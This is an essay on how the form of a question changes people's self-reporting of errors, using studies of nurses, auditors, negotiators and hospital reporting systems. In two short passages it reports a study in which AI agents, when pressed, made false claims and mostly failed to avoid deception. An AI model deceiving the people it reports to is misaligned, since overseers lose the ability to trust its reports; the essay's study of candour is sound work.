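# How the form of questioning affects self-reporting of errors inside organisations

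## Why people keep quiet about mistakes, and what a question changes

Self-reporting of errors means telling one's organisation about mistakes one made or noticed at work. An organisation can wait for a volunteered report, which someone makes unprompted, or it can put a direct question to a particular person about a specified kind of event. Psychologists, economists and safety researchers have studied both, mostly in hospitals, aviation and the laboratory. Nobody appears to have run an experiment at an AI company in which managers ask a random half of the staff and wait for the other half to come forward, so predictions about the effect of asking there have to rest on evidence from other workplaces.

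Suppose an engineer at an AI developer looks after a training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data. She opens a configuration file for an unrelated reason and sees that a filter meant to keep certain documents out of the training data may have been off for two days. The model looks fine. Checking would take her a day, and if she is right, somebody may have to repeat part of the run. She could write to the person in charge, but she closes the file and gets on with her work. A week later, the person in charge asks her whether the filter was on throughout the run. She can describe what she saw or say yes despite her doubts.

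If she believes that her colleagues would want to know, closing the file is a lie of omission, which means withholding something one knows the other party would want to know, without saying anything false. Answering yes is a lie of commission, which means stating something one believes to be false. Both withhold the same information, but most people do not regard them as equally bad, and much of the effect of a direct question depends on that difference.

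### Three reasons for silence

*Error reporting in organizations* (Zhao and Olivera, 2006) divides error reporting into detecting the error, assessing the situation and choosing a response. A person can fail to report at any stage. The engineer may never notice the setting. She may notice it but decide that two days without a filter doesn't need reporting, or she may know that it matters but fear what will happen to her.

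In *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting*, Archer, Hull and colleagues (2017) found 748 mentions of barriers to reporting in 110 health care studies. Fear of adverse consequences was the most common, with 161 mentions. The level of harm accounted for 40, as staff tended not to report incidents that had caused the patient little or no harm. Uncertainty about what counts as an adverse event or a near miss (something that could have caused harm but did not) accounted for 31, and failure to recognise an error for 7. These counts give a rough idea of how often each barrier comes up, but they are weak evidence of how strongly each one affects reporting. The low count for unrecognised errors is not reassuring, because 72 of the studies were questionnaires, and staff cannot describe an error they never noticed.

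Questions are least useful for uncovering errors that nobody noticed. An engineer who never opened the file will sincerely say no when asked whether anything went wrong with the run. A narrower question, such as whether the filter was on from the 3rd to the 9th, may prompt her to look, but it then works as a request for a search, and her answer is only about as reliable as that search.

A direct question makes far more difference when people noticed the event but thought it too small to mention. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a review of research on incident reporting, includes a survey of 229 nurses in four Jordanian hospitals. Of those nurses, 51.5% thought that a medication error should be "serious" before anyone reports it. A nurse who leaves out a minor error for this reason is applying a different threshold from the one her hospital would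 choose, not hiding the error. When someone asks her directly about a specified kind of event, the person asking sets the threshold, and she can answer truthfully without changing her mind about what is serious.

People who keep quiet out of fear are the difficult case. In *Attempting to protect self and patient*, an interview study of intensive care nurses, one nurse mentions their own errors only when a patient might otherwise be seriously harmed or die, and then only to a colleague who will not report them. This nurse has noticed the error and understands its importance. A question makes it harder for someone in that position to keep quiet, but it doesn't make admitting the error any safer.

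Several reasons for keeping quiet often coexist in one workforce. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses*, surveyed 872 nurses at a Chinese infectious disease hospital, who recalled a total of 747 exposures over twelve months. The nurses had never formally reported 373 of these, about half. Among those who had left an exposure unreported, 44.8% gave strong weight to the fear that others would blame them or think them careless, and 22.0% to the belief that the risk was negligible. An exposure to blood is not necessarily anyone's error. The nurses were also answering researchers who collected no direct personal identifiers, which is much easier than answering a ward manager, so the survey does not predict how many unreported exposures they would disclose to a manager.

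Some people keep quiet for reasons other than these three. Archer and colleagues also found 50 mentions of workload, 29 of the time a report takes and 53 of a poor opinion of reporting, typically because staff thought nothing would improve. *Development of a multicomponent intervention to improve medication error reporting*, a recent project in Chinese hospitals, lists time pressure and workflow burden alongside uncertainty and worry about blame. A question helps with some of these problems because answering it takes less effort than finding and filling in a form.

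### Why silence feels safer than a false answer

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, asked 57 students to rate the morality of people who harm others by acting or by failing to act. In one story, a witness named Ellen knows that a man from her town caused a car accident. She wants to spare him in every ending, but in some she tells the police that the other driver was at fault, and in others she tells them nothing. Thirty-nine students (68%) rated each silence as less bad than the matching lie, and none did the reverse. In another story, a tennis player either recommends a salad dressing to an opponent who is allergic to it or watches him order it, and 65% judged the watching less harshly. One student explained that it was the opponent's "responsibility to ask". Several students condemned lying but did not count deliberate, misleading silence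 as lying.

These students saw the endings side by side, which might have prompted them to draw a distinction. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, therefore repeated the experiment with 313 people who each read only one ending of each story. Those who read about harm through action still judged it more immoral, by a little under half a standard deviation (d = 0.45 to 0.47), and more intentional. The effect is moderate, and about a third of the students in the original study did not show it. Both studies measured judgements of strangers in stories. *The Omission Strategy* connects such judgements to conduct, arguing that people choose omissions partly because others will condemn them less.

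One sensible reason that Spranca and colleagues give for leniency towards omissions is that an omission may come from ignorance, while a commission usually does not. Silence therefore offers deniability, meaning that a person can plausibly claim not to have known, said or done something. If a colleague discovers next month that the filter was off, the engineer who kept quiet can say that she never looked at that part of the file, or that two days did not seem worth a message. If she told the person in charge that the filter was on, she can only make the much weaker claim that she misremembered.

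Deniability can also protect a report. Hard garbling is a survey method that automatically records a known share of "no" answers as "yes", so an employee whose form shows a "yes" can say the computer may have put it there. An ordinary direct question gives the engineer no such protection, because her honest answer is recorded unaltered under her name. Asking her therefore removes the deniability of silence without making an admission deniable, and should produce both more admissions and more lies. *Trilemma* (2026) found both effects, though its subjects were AI agents rather than staff. Pressing the agents for their reasons roughly doubled disclosure and raised false claims from 13% to 30%.

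### A small model of the choice

A toy calculation, with numbers invented for illustration, shows when a question brings out the truth and when it brings out a lie. Let r be the harm to the engineer, by her own measure, of reporting the error, such as embarrassment, lost time or a worse evaluation. If she does not report it, the error surfaces with probability q, and she then receives a penalty s. If it surfaces after she has denied it in answer to a question, she receives a further penalty l for the lie.

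Suppose an employee has made a mistake that will be discovered with probability q. If nobody asks about it and she stays silent, her expected penalty is q × s, where s is the penalty if the mistake is discovered. She reports it if the penalty for reporting, r, is lower than that. If someone asks her directly, she has to either admit the mistake or deny it. A denial adds a penalty for lying, l, if the mistake is discovered, so her expected penalty rises to q × (s + l), and she reports if r is below that. With q = 0.2, s = 10 and l = 10, she reports if r is below 2 when nobody asks and below 4 when someone does.

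| Cost of reporting (r) | Nobody asks | Somebody asks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She reports | She reports |
| 3 | She stays silent | She discloses |
| 5 | She stays silent | She lies |

The question turns silence into disclosure only for people whose r lies between the two thresholds, which are q × l apart. If errors never surface on their own, or if the organisation treats a denied error no worse than a concealed one, the thresholds are equal and asking has no effect. The organisation could get the engineer with r = 5 to disclose when asked by raising q above 0.25 through audits, raising l above 15 through harsher treatment of lies, or bringing r below 4 by reducing the consequences of admitting an error.

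Auditing firms provide real examples of r and q. Gold, Gronewold and Salterio (2010), in *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator*, point out that an auditor who reports an error after colleagues have reviewed the file can hurt her own evaluation and expose the supervisors who missed it. This harm is r, and it grows with time. For q, they cite experiments in which review rarely caught more than half of the errors researchers had planted. The tennis story gives some support for l, since 34 of the students would have made the player pay more for recommending the dressing than for keeping quiet about it.

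In an experiment by Gold and colleagues, over 190 auditors said how willing they would be to report an error in a hypothetical case. A climate of blame made them less willing to report a peer's error but did not measurably change their willingness to report their own. The model misses this difference because it gives each person a single r. If a colleague caused the wrong setting, the engineer has a further reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means telling on him.

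The model leaves out guilt too. People can feel guilty about lying even if the error never surfaces, so guilt would add a fixed penalty for lying, and people would sometimes tell the truth even if q were zero. It is less clear how much guilt they feel about merely staying silent; Gold and colleagues mention research in which senior auditors rarely saw an ethical problem in leaving their own errors unreported. The model also includes no benefit from reporting, although among the nurses whom Tang and colleagues surveyed, 48.3% of those who had left an exposure unreported had received none of five follow-up services, against 0.6% of those who reported everything. Other omissions are evasive answers ("I'd have to check"), errors that nobody noticed, and the possibility that the question makes the engineer think somebody already knows, which would raise her estimate of q.

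### Anonymity, confidentiality and immunity

Organisations that want to lower r usually promise some kind of protection, and the kinds are easily confused. Anonymity means that nobody who receives the report can tell who made it. Confidentiality means that the recipient knows who made the report but promises not to pass the name on. Immunity means that the organisation promises, within stated limits, not to punish a reported error, but it does not hide the reporter's name.

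If the engineer sends an anonymous note about the filter, the recipient cannot ask her which two days she meant. The note may identify her anyway if only three people had access to the file. If someone later traces the error to her, she may be unable to prove that she reported it, so she still risks s. A confidential report lets the recipient ask her questions and confirm that she reported the error, but she then depends on that person's discretion and on whether anybody can compel them to talk. Neither anonymity nor confidentiality helps her much if the person in charge of the run is the one asking her face to face.

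Immunity would still apply after that conversation, but it protects people only from formal consequences. Of the 161 mentions of fear that Archer and colleagues counted in their review, 30 concerned litigation and 10 damage to a career, which an organisation or a legislature can do something about. Another 22 concerned the judgement of others and 12 the effect on relationships, and no policy can stop colleagues from thinking less of someone. Staff do seem to value formal protections. Archer and colleagues also counted 22 mentions of a non-punitive policy as a help to reporting and 16 of anonymity or confidentiality, though they grouped the last two together, so the count doesn't show which of them people wanted.

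### Why a count of reports does not measure errors

The number of reports an organisation receives is the number of errors, multiplied by the share that people notice, multiplied by the share of noticed errors that they report. A rise in reports can come from any of the three. If a company's staff make 100 errors one year and report 20, then make 80 the next year and report 40, the number of reports has doubled even though the company has become safer. The unreported share is often large enough for this to matter. Archer and colleagues quote an estimate that between 50% and 96% of incidents in American health care go unreported. If staff who report 10% of incidents become slightly more candid and report 15%, the count rises by half with no additional errors.

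In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) expected hospital units with better leadership and working relationships to have fewer drug errors. Across eight units, she instead found higher detected error rates where staff rated their nurse manager and their unit more highly. She interpreted this to mean that detected error rates reflect both the errors people make and their willingness to report them, and that willingness may be the stronger influence where errors have serious consequences. The sample was small, and the study was not designed to test this explanation, which she reached after seeing the result, as she recounts in Behavioral Scientist's *The Intelligent Failure that Led to the Discovery of Psychological Safety*.

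According to a research summary by Psych Safety, voluntary reports of near misses in American aviation rose sharply while the reporting system was free of blame, and collapsed when the law changed to allow the reports to be used against pilots. It is unlikely that flying suddenly became that much safer, so pilots were probably leaving more near misses unreported.

An organisation that starts asking staff directly about mistakes should therefore expect its count of reported errors to rise. A manager who mistakes this rise for a decline in quality and starts blaming people will raise r for everyone who has not yet answered. To tell a change in errors from a change in candour, the organisation needs a second count that does not depend on anyone's willingness to speak, such as a review of the records or a set of deliberately planted errors.

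## Negotiators and job candidates who are asked, or not asked, about a problem

In a laboratory negotiation, the researchers usually supply the problem themselves, so they know what each participant could reveal and can tell a concealed fault from an absent one without counting faults separately. *Curtailing Deception* (Schweitzer and Croson, 1999) reports two negotiation studies of how direct questions affect deception, one with 80 participants and one with 74 pairs. In the first, direct questions and solidarity between the parties both reduced deception. In the second, direct questions were especially good at reducing lies of omission but may have increased lies of commission.

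*How to Negotiate with a Liar* (John, 2016) reports the results of one of these experiments, in which negotiators held information that weakened their bargaining power. None of them disclosed it unprompted. When the other side asked about it, 61% told the truth and 39% lied.

Out of 100 such negotiators, all would withhold the information if nobody asked. If somebody asked, about 61 would reveal it and 39 would deny it. Asking would therefore reduce the number who deceive, whether by omission or by lying, from 100 to 39, but someone who counted only outright lies would conclude that it had made these people less honest. John describes a hypothetical business owner who says nothing about worn-out equipment and insists that he would have told the truth if the buyer had asked. On these figures, about three in five such owners would be right.

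People distinguish silence from lying in their own conduct as well as when they judge others. *Legitimate lies* (2016) describes four experiments, including an online coin-toss game with money to win, in which participants could gain from deceiving. They were more willing to withhold the truth than to lie actively. Many people therefore seem to deceive only when they can do it by omission, and a direct question takes that option away. By contrast, only about a quarter of the AI agents in *Trilemma* avoided deception, whether or not anyone pressed them for reasons.

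A denial is still useful evidence for the buyer. Suppose that half of 100 sellers have a problem, and that they behave like the negotiators in John's figures. If the buyer doesn't ask, all 100 stay silent, and half of them have a problem. If the buyer asks, about 30 admit the problem, 20 deny it falsely and 50 deny it truthfully, so 20 of the 70 denials are false, or a little under 30%. Asking therefore leaves the buyer better off, provided they don't take a denial as proof. The Program on Negotiation's *Learn How to Detect Lies in Negotiation* reports that Schweitzer and Croson advise checking the other side's claims externally and getting warranties in writing.

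The 61% and 39% add up to 100%, so they leave no separate category for evasive answers, which are common in ordinary conversation. John cites research by Rogers and Norton in which listeners usually failed to notice that a speaker had answered a different question, often because they had forgotten the original one. They noticed more often when they could see the question while the speaker replied. John therefore recommends bringing written questions to a negotiation and checking after each reply whether it gave the information requested.

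### Three wordings of one question

Schweitzer and Croson predicted that specific questions would draw more honest answers than general ones. They also expected an open question, such as what a product's return rate is, to work better than asking the other side to confirm that the rate is low. Minson, VanEpps and colleagues (2018) later compared three wordings experimentally in *Eliciting the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth*.

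Suppose a manager wants to know whether an engineer skipped a test before a software release. She could ask a general question ("How did the testing go?"), one that presumes there is no problem ("You didn't skip any of the tests, did you?"), or one that presumes there is ("Which tests did you skip?"). Minson and colleagues call the last two positive and negative assumption questions, respectively. The table gives the share of people who disclosed the problem in each of their experiments.

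| Experiment | General question | Presumes no problem | Presumes a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own conduct at work, online (900 people) | 0% | 18.8% | 28.0% |
| Staff complaints, face to face (101 people) | 12.1% | 39.4% | 100% |
| Faulty iPod, online chat (219 people) | 8.1% | 61.1% | 89.0% |
| Personal email or social media in work time, online | 1.1% | 6.8% | 29.7% |
| Gaming in work time, online | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

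The last two rows come from a single experiment with 500 people, who shared one general question about how they used their work time.

In the face-to-face experiment, participants at an American business school played hiring managers at a consulting firm. Each met a job candidate who was secretly working with the researchers. The managers knew that the firm had settled a lawsuit over its treatment of junior staff and had since logged 162 official complaints. They expected an extra dollar if the candidate took the job. Every candidate first mentioned that the firm had had some trouble in the past, then asked what the culture was like now, asked the manager to confirm that there had been no major complaints since the lawsuit, or asked how many there had been.

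All 35 managers who heard the "how many" question acknowledged the complaints. Only 4 of the 33 who heard the general question did so, even though the candidate had just brought up the firm's past. Managers who heard the general question talked about perks instead, mentioning on average 1.9 of three (casual Fridays, free morning coffee and less travel), compared with 0.7 for those who heard "how many". About 70% of the managers who heard either of the other two questions also mentioned the firm's system for tracking complaints, compared with 46% of those who heard "how many". Managers can truthfully mention this system to make the situation sound under control.

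Managers in all three groups rated their own honesty about equally. Those who had left out the complaints may have been reluctant to admit deceiving anyone, or they may have thought that such a general question did not require a complete answer. An engineer who is asked "How did the testing go?" and describes only the tests that passed may sincerely feel she has answered the question.

The 100% figure is based only on whether a manager acknowledged any complaints, as recorded by the researchers' assistants, which is a much weaker test than whether the manager gave the true number. The questions also differed in the kind of answer they called for, as well as in what they presumed. A manager can agree that there have been no complaints with a single word, but "how many" calls for a number, and answering "none" would have been a very specific lie.

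The iPod experiment was similar, but the sellers had no tracking system or morale programme to talk about. They knew that the device had frozen twice and that the repair had wiped all the owner's music each time. They negotiated by chat with a supposed buyer, which was actually a script, and expected a bonus of 5% of the selling price. When the buyer asked "What problems does it have?", 65 of 73 sellers disclosed the freezing, compared with 44 of 72 (61%) when the buyer asked the more reassuring "It doesn't have any problems, does it?" The 61% matches Schweitzer and Croson's figure by coincidence. Sellers who did not mention the freezing did not necessarily deny it.

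In the remaining experiments, people answered about their own conduct, so many of them had nothing to disclose. The 900 online workers imagined an interview for an internship and described their real current or most recent job. The interviewer asked about faking a sick day, gossiping about a coworker or using work time for personal email and social media. Questions that presumed the behaviour raised admissions overall, but not for gossip, where the two specific wordings drew admissions equally often. General questions drew no admissions, but someone who described a typical working week without mentioning personal email may not have guessed what the interviewer wanted to know.

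Minson and colleagues also asked 203 American college students about 23 risky or unethical behaviours. One version of each question began "How many times in the last year have you", and the other asked students to confirm that they hadn't done the thing at all. Students admitted to an average of 5.9 behaviours under the first wording and 4.0 under the second.

None of these experiments tested a specific question that presumes nothing, such as "Did you skip any of the tests?", which many managers would ask first. Minson and colleagues list this neutral wording as a subject for future research. Their results support naming the problem and not inviting a denial, but they don't show how much it helps to presume that the problem exists.

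### Why presuming a problem brings out more

Minson and colleagues explain their results by what people infer about the asker. A general question suggests that the asker doesn't know what problem to look for. A question that presumes all is well suggests that the asker knows about the possible problem but is unwilling to press the point, while one that presumes a problem suggests that the asker knows about it and is ready to persist. In The Saturday Evening Post's *How to Get an Honest Answer* (2018), Minson says that direct, assertive questions signal that the asker is "not easily fooled".

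The sellers' ratings of the iPod buyer fit this explanation. On a five-point scale, they rated the buyer's knowledge at 2.3 after the general question, 3.2 after the reassuring question and 3.7 after the question that presumed a problem. Their ratings of the buyer's assertiveness rose in the same order, from 2.8 to 3.3 to 3.8. In the statistical analysis, perceived knowledge accounted for about 43% of the gain in honesty from asking a specific question instead of a general one (0.38 of 0.88 points). Perceived assertiveness accounted for only about 12% of the gain from presuming a problem (0.11 of 0.92 points).

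Even these shares may be too high, because the sellers rated the buyer after they had answered. Among other things, they rated how aware the buyer was that the iPod might have a problem. A seller who had just described two crashes had an obvious reason to give a high rating, whatever she had thought of the buyer beforehand. Some of the link between perceived knowledge and honesty may therefore exist because honest answers raised the ratings.

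A study of voters by Hanmer, Banks and White, which Minson and colleagues cite, provides better support. People who thought the researchers would verify their answers admitted more often that they hadn't voted. In the previous section's model, believing that the asker can check raises the expected penalty for a denial. A manager can create that belief by naming the release and the test, as long as she knows something about them.

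John's simpler explanation is that people find it easier to lie by agreeing with a false statement than by contradicting a true one. In the 900-person experiment, both specific wordings ended in "right?", so answering "yes" admitted the behaviour under one wording and denied it under the other. A general tendency to agree would produce part of the difference even if participants inferred nothing about the asker. This tendency explains the iPod result less easily, because nobody can answer "What problems does it have?" by agreeing.

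Minson and colleagues also consider that a question presuming a problem might make the behaviour seem normal. A manager who asks how far over budget a project is implies that projects often go over budget, which makes the admission less embarrassing. Survey researchers have tried to get this effect with forgiving introductions and face-saving answers, with inconsistent results. John and two colleagues, however, found that New York Times readers were 27% more likely to admit unethical acts after reading that most other participants had admitted them than after reading that only a few had.

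An indirect question can get more admissions than a direct one. In another study with New York Times readers, John and her collaborators asked one group directly whether they had done certain things. The other group rated how ethical the same acts were, using one scale if they had done them and a different scale if they hadn't, so their choice of scale showed whether they had. Readers in the second group were about 1.5 times as likely to admit the behaviour. These results are compatible with Schweitzer and Croson's, since a direct question can bring out far more than silence does and still bring out less than an indirect one.

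People may also draw conclusions from what the asker says before the question. John describes experiments by Singer, Hippler and Schwarz in which fewer than half of the people given a strong assurance of confidentiality agreed to fill in a harmless survey, compared with about 75% of those given none. The assurance apparently made them wonder what they needed protection from. An engineer who has skipped a required test already knows the subject is sensitive, so a promise of confidentiality may alarm her less and be more useful to her.

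### Resentment and false admissions

The 500-person experiment also measured how people judged an interviewer who asked assertive questions. In a pilot, 74% of participants knew someone who used work time for personal email or social media, but only 25% knew someone who used it for online gaming. Minson and colleagues then asked people to imagine an interview question about one of these and rate the interviewer's warmth and competence. The average rating was 4.85 when the interviewer asked a general question. For email, it was 4.63 when the interviewer presumed innocence and 4.30 when they presumed guilt. For gaming, the ratings were 4.04 and 3.77.

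The subject of the question affected the interviewer's score more than the presumption did. Asking about gaming instead of email lowered the score by over half a point under either wording, while presuming guilt instead of innocence lowered it by about 0.3 points. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between the two wordings was not statistically reliable for either subject. In the hiring experiment, where the complaints were real and the candidate had already alluded to the firm's trouble, the managers gave the candidate about the same rating whichever question they heard.

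"Which tests did you skip?" probably won't offend a team where everyone sometimes skips slow tests, but it sounds like an accusation on a team where skipping is unheard of. Minson and colleagues recommend assertive questions mainly for common problems, and for uncommon ones only when the information is worth the bad feeling. But in safety work, the most important errors may also be rare. A manager has a stronger case for presuming a rare error when she has some evidence of it, which she can then mention.

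Questions that presume a problem could also lead people to admit to things that never happened. The hiring and iPod experiments can't rule this out, because every participant had a real problem to disclose. The surveys can't either, because the researchers couldn't check what people had done at work or college and counted every admission as a disclosure. If some people admitted to a behaviour just to agree with the interviewer, the question would seem more effective than it was.

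Presuming that people gamed at work raised admissions only from 1.0% to 1.9%, a difference well within chance, which offers some reassurance. Most people evidently don't confess to something they know they haven't done, at least in an online survey, but they may be more suggestible when they aren't sure. In a 1975 experiment by Loftus, which Minson and colleagues describe, people watched a film of a car on a country road. Some then answered a question that mentioned the car passing a barn, though the film showed no barn. A week later, these people were more likely than others to remember seeing one. An engineer trying to recall a release from last spring is more like Loftus's viewers than like someone who knows whether he plays games at work.

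Even a small rate of false admission can matter when the error is rare. Suppose a company asks 1,000 engineers which tests they skipped, and only 20 skipped any. If 90% of those 20 admit it, the company gets 18 true admissions. If 2% of the other 980 misremember or go along with the question's assumption that they skipped some, it also gets about 20 false ones, so more than half of its admissions are wrong. The company should therefore check an admission against the test records before acting on it, just as it should check a denial.

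### From strangers to colleagues

Participants in these experiments had very little to lose. A hiring manager gave up at most a dollar. Used iPods like the one in the experiment were selling for about $30 to $70, so the seller's whole bonus was roughly $1.50 to $3.50. An engineer who admits skipping a test may be risking a promotion, so more staff might lie than the 39% who did in Schweitzer and Croson's experiment.

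However, the participants also had little to fear from lying, since the iPod seller faced no penalty if the buyer later discovered the fault. Under the cost model without guilt, a question should have no effect here, yet disclosure rose from 8% to 61% or 89% depending on the wording. Part of the rise may come from drawing the seller's attention to problems, but a dislike of lying probably accounts for much of the rest. Employees presumably share that dislike, and they also have to consider that someone may investigate. The experiments therefore give good reason to expect that asking staff about problems will reveal more than waiting for them to report, though they can't be used to predict a particular percentage.

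Continuing relationships probably help too. Schweitzer and Croson found less deception where there was solidarity between the parties, which John summarises as people lying less to those they know and trust than to strangers. Most of the experiments involved a single short encounter. Boles, Croson and Murnighan (2000), in *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining*, had pairs bargain four times in a row, but the pairs were anonymous, unlike colleagues. A manager who treats an honest answer fairly makes the next one easier to give, but she can lose her staff's trust as easily as she gains it. The interviewer ratings came from one imagined question by a stranger, so they don't show how staff feel after repeated accusing questions.

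The presumption itself could become less effective with frequent use. According to Minson and colleagues, it works because it makes the asker seem well informed. If a manager asks every engineer after every release which tests they skipped, the engineers will soon realise that she asks everyone and knows nothing in particular. The question would still be specific and still rule out silence, but they would no longer take it as a sign that she had found something.

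Minson and colleagues studied people of roughly equal status and say the results might differ between managers and staff. They suggest that employees may answer a manager's assertive questions honestly, while managers may resent such questions from employees. Two of the researchers, Yip and Schweitzer, nevertheless recommend asking questions that presume a problem in ordinary workplace conversations, including with one's manager, in *How to Phrase Your Questions When You Need Honest Answers* (2025). Their main example is an analyst who asks a project leader what concerns she has about him joining her team and learns that she doubts his assertiveness. The analyst is a composite of several real cases, so the story illustrates the advice but doesn't test it.

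They also suggest asking a job candidate whether anything is holding them back, "such as a competing offer". A candidate can answer no, so this is close to the neutral specific wording that the 2018 experiments did not include. It may well be a good question, but the 89% and 100% disclosure rates came from blunter ones.

Yip and Schweitzer put preparation before wording. Special investigators at an auto insurer told them that detailed work before an interview, such as talking to witnesses and searching databases, was a key reason for their success. A manager who reads the test log first can ask about a specific gap in it. Yip and Schweitzer also recommend asking for minute details or going through events out of order, which makes lies harder to sustain. That may suit a fraud investigation, but an honest engineer can also stumble over the details of a busy week. After such an interview, she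 may hesitate to mention her next mistake.

Records can also change what people lie about. *Promoting Less Complex and More Honest Price Negotiations*, a study of online used-car sales, gave negotiators authenticated data about the car. In one round with 50 participants, only 10% of 49 statements about the data were false, significantly less than in conventional negotiations. But deception about the price rose by 185%, and sellers also invented other offers, so the lies had moved to claims that were harder to refute. Similarly, an engineer whose test log has a gap is unlikely to claim that the test ran, but she could say she thought a colleague had approved skipping it. Warwick Business School advises employers to ask job candidates for evidence instead of accepting ambiguous answers. The same approach would help here, as the manager can ask who approved the omission and where they recorded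 the approval.

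## Hospital staff: volunteered reports, prompted reports and errors found in records

Patient records serve much the same purpose as the test log in the previous section. Doctors and nurses write down a patient's bleeding or infection in order to treat it, so a reviewer can later find harm that nobody reported as an incident. Researchers have compared reports that staff volunteered, reports that staff made when prompted, and the records themselves.

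These comparisons concern harm more than errors. An adverse event is harm that a patient suffers as a result of medical care, and it can happen without any error, as when a patient reacts badly to a drug that the doctor was right to prescribe. A nurse who doesn't report such a reaction isn't necessarily concealing an error.

### What the reporting systems missed

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) is a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, who audits federal health programmes. It used a random sample of 780 patients who had left hospital in October 2008 and had Medicare, the federal insurance that mainly covers older people. After an initial screening, doctors read the records in 420 cases and found 302 harmful events. Investigators then described each event to the hospital where it had happened and asked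 whether an incident reporting system had captured it. Hospitals answered for 293 of the events.

Every hospital that replied had a reporting system, but these systems had captured only 40 of the 293 events, or 14%. Staff had reported 2 of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient. The unreported ones included four deaths from bleeding after treatment with blood thinners. The true share may be a little higher than 14%, because the investigators asked two years after the events, and some hospitals may have lost reports or been reluctant to hand them over. A smaller comparison, *‘Global Trigger Tool’ Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Whittington and colleagues, 2011), similarly found that voluntary reporting and a set of official safety indicators missed 90% of adverse events at three leading American hospitals.

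The inspector general's office also asked hospitals why staff had not reported the other events. The table gives the administrators' answers as shares of all 293 events, with small discrepancies from rounding.

| What happened | Share of all events |
|---|---|
| Staff reported the event | 14% |
| Staff commonly report this type of event but did not this time | 25% |
| Staff did not think the event reportable | 62% |
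| – no error was apparent | 12% |
| – it was an expected outcome or side effect | 12% |
| – it did little harm, or staff put the harm right | 11% |
| – it was not on the hospital's mandatory list | 9% |
| – it happens often | 8% |
| – symptoms appeared after the patient went home | 5% |
| – the patient had a history of similar events | 4% |
| – the hospital gave no reason | 2% |

Most of the 62% was harm that staff could see but did not consider reportable. The only harm they clearly could not see was symptoms that appeared after discharge. Asking staff directly about a specific harm could identify many of the other cases. For example, "Did any of your patients bleed after a blood thinner this week?" would cover bleeding that staff regard as an expected side effect, which "Did you make any mistakes?" would miss.

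Administrators at 34 of the hospitals said in interviews that they wanted staff to report any harm, yet none of these hospitals kept a list of the events that staff had to report. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 catheter-related events, such as infections. Fear and paperwork are unlikely to explain such a wide gap, since the same reporting systems covered both kinds of harm. Hospitals often single out falls in their safety work, but the clearer expectations this creates probably explain only part of the gap, because falls are also sudden and hard to miss, whereas an infection develops over days.

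The 25% are lapses by the hospitals' own standards. Administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed that somebody else would file the report. If staff had reported all of these events, the systems would have captured 38% instead of 14%. Staff therefore reported at most about 37% (14 out of 38) of the harm that they supposedly report routinely. Asking a particular nurse should help here even if she already knows the rules, because she can no longer leave the report to a colleague.

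Fear does not appear in the table, although it was the most common barrier in the studies that Archer and colleagues reviewed. The administrators were explaining, two years later, why other people had not reported. A nurse who had kept quiet out of fear is unlikely to have told them, and an administrator may find it more comfortable to attribute silence to misunderstanding than to fear. The split between 62% and 25% is therefore a rough guide to what staff were thinking, and some of the 62% may have known that they should report.

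Gaps in internal reporting also limit what outsiders learn, even when the law requires hospitals to report. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting Systems*, about 12% of harmful events nationally met a state's requirements for reporting, but hospitals reported only 1%. Hospitals' own incident systems had not identified most of the unreported events that met the requirements.

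### Did reporting improve?

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018 and found that hospitals had missed 49% of the harmful events. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals had captured 94 of 266 events, about 35%, and the investigators could not tell what had happened with the remaining 16%.

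The increase from 14% to 35% doesn't show whether nurses and doctors had become more willing to volunteer what they knew, because the later study counted events that any surveillance system had picked up. Reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%, so hospitals may just have become better at searching.

The reasons for missing events had changed less. *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm. Hospitals said that another 20% were hard to distinguish from the patient's illness, and that it was not standard practice to record 16% (Fierce Healthcare gives 18%). They admitted that they should have captured 8%.

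In the earlier study, staff would normally have reported about 29% of the events they missed (25 out of 86). The drop to 8% might mean that staff had fewer lapses. It might also mean that hospitals expected less of them, since several required reports only of harm that led to serious injury or death. Under a narrow definition, some failures to report no longer count as lapses, so a hospital's compliance improves without it learning of any more events. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* quotes the investigators' complaint that an event reportable at one hospital may not be reportable at another. They recommended that two federal agencies help align the definitions, and the inspector general's office still lists this recommendation as unimplemented.

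### Asking junior doctors

Doctors see a lot of harm that they never formally report. Nurses filed 31 of the 40 reports in the 2012 study, and in another group of hospitals with an electronic reporting system, doctors filed less than 2% of reports. Researchers studying what prompting could add therefore began with junior doctors, who spend most of the day with patients.

In *Physician reporting compared with medical-record review to identify adverse medical events*, O'Neil and colleagues (1993) set up a channel for junior doctors at an American teaching hospital to report adverse events by hospital email. It ran for four months and covered 3,146 admissions. Reviewers separately searched the same patients' records. The doctors' reports identified 89 adverse events and the record review 85, but only 41 patients appeared in both sets, so each method missed roughly half of what the other found.

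The doctors' reports were also more useful for preventing harm. Reviewers judged 62.5% of the events that doctors reported to be preventable, against 32% of those from the records. Reporting cost about $15,000, or roughly $170 per event, and the record review cost about $54,000, or roughly $635 per event. The study shows that doctors with a convenient way to report can match an expensive record search. It didn't compare them with doctors who had only the ordinary incident system, so it doesn't measure how much they would have reported anyway.

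Weingart (2000), in *Confidential clinician-reported surveillance of adverse events among medical inpatients*, came closer to measuring that. He and his colleagues questioned junior doctors on a medical unit of a Boston teaching hospital, in person during morning rounds and sometimes by email. They asked about obstacles to good care and injuries caused by care. The interviewers, who were the doctors' peers according to *Confidential interviews find more adverse events*, promised confidentiality.

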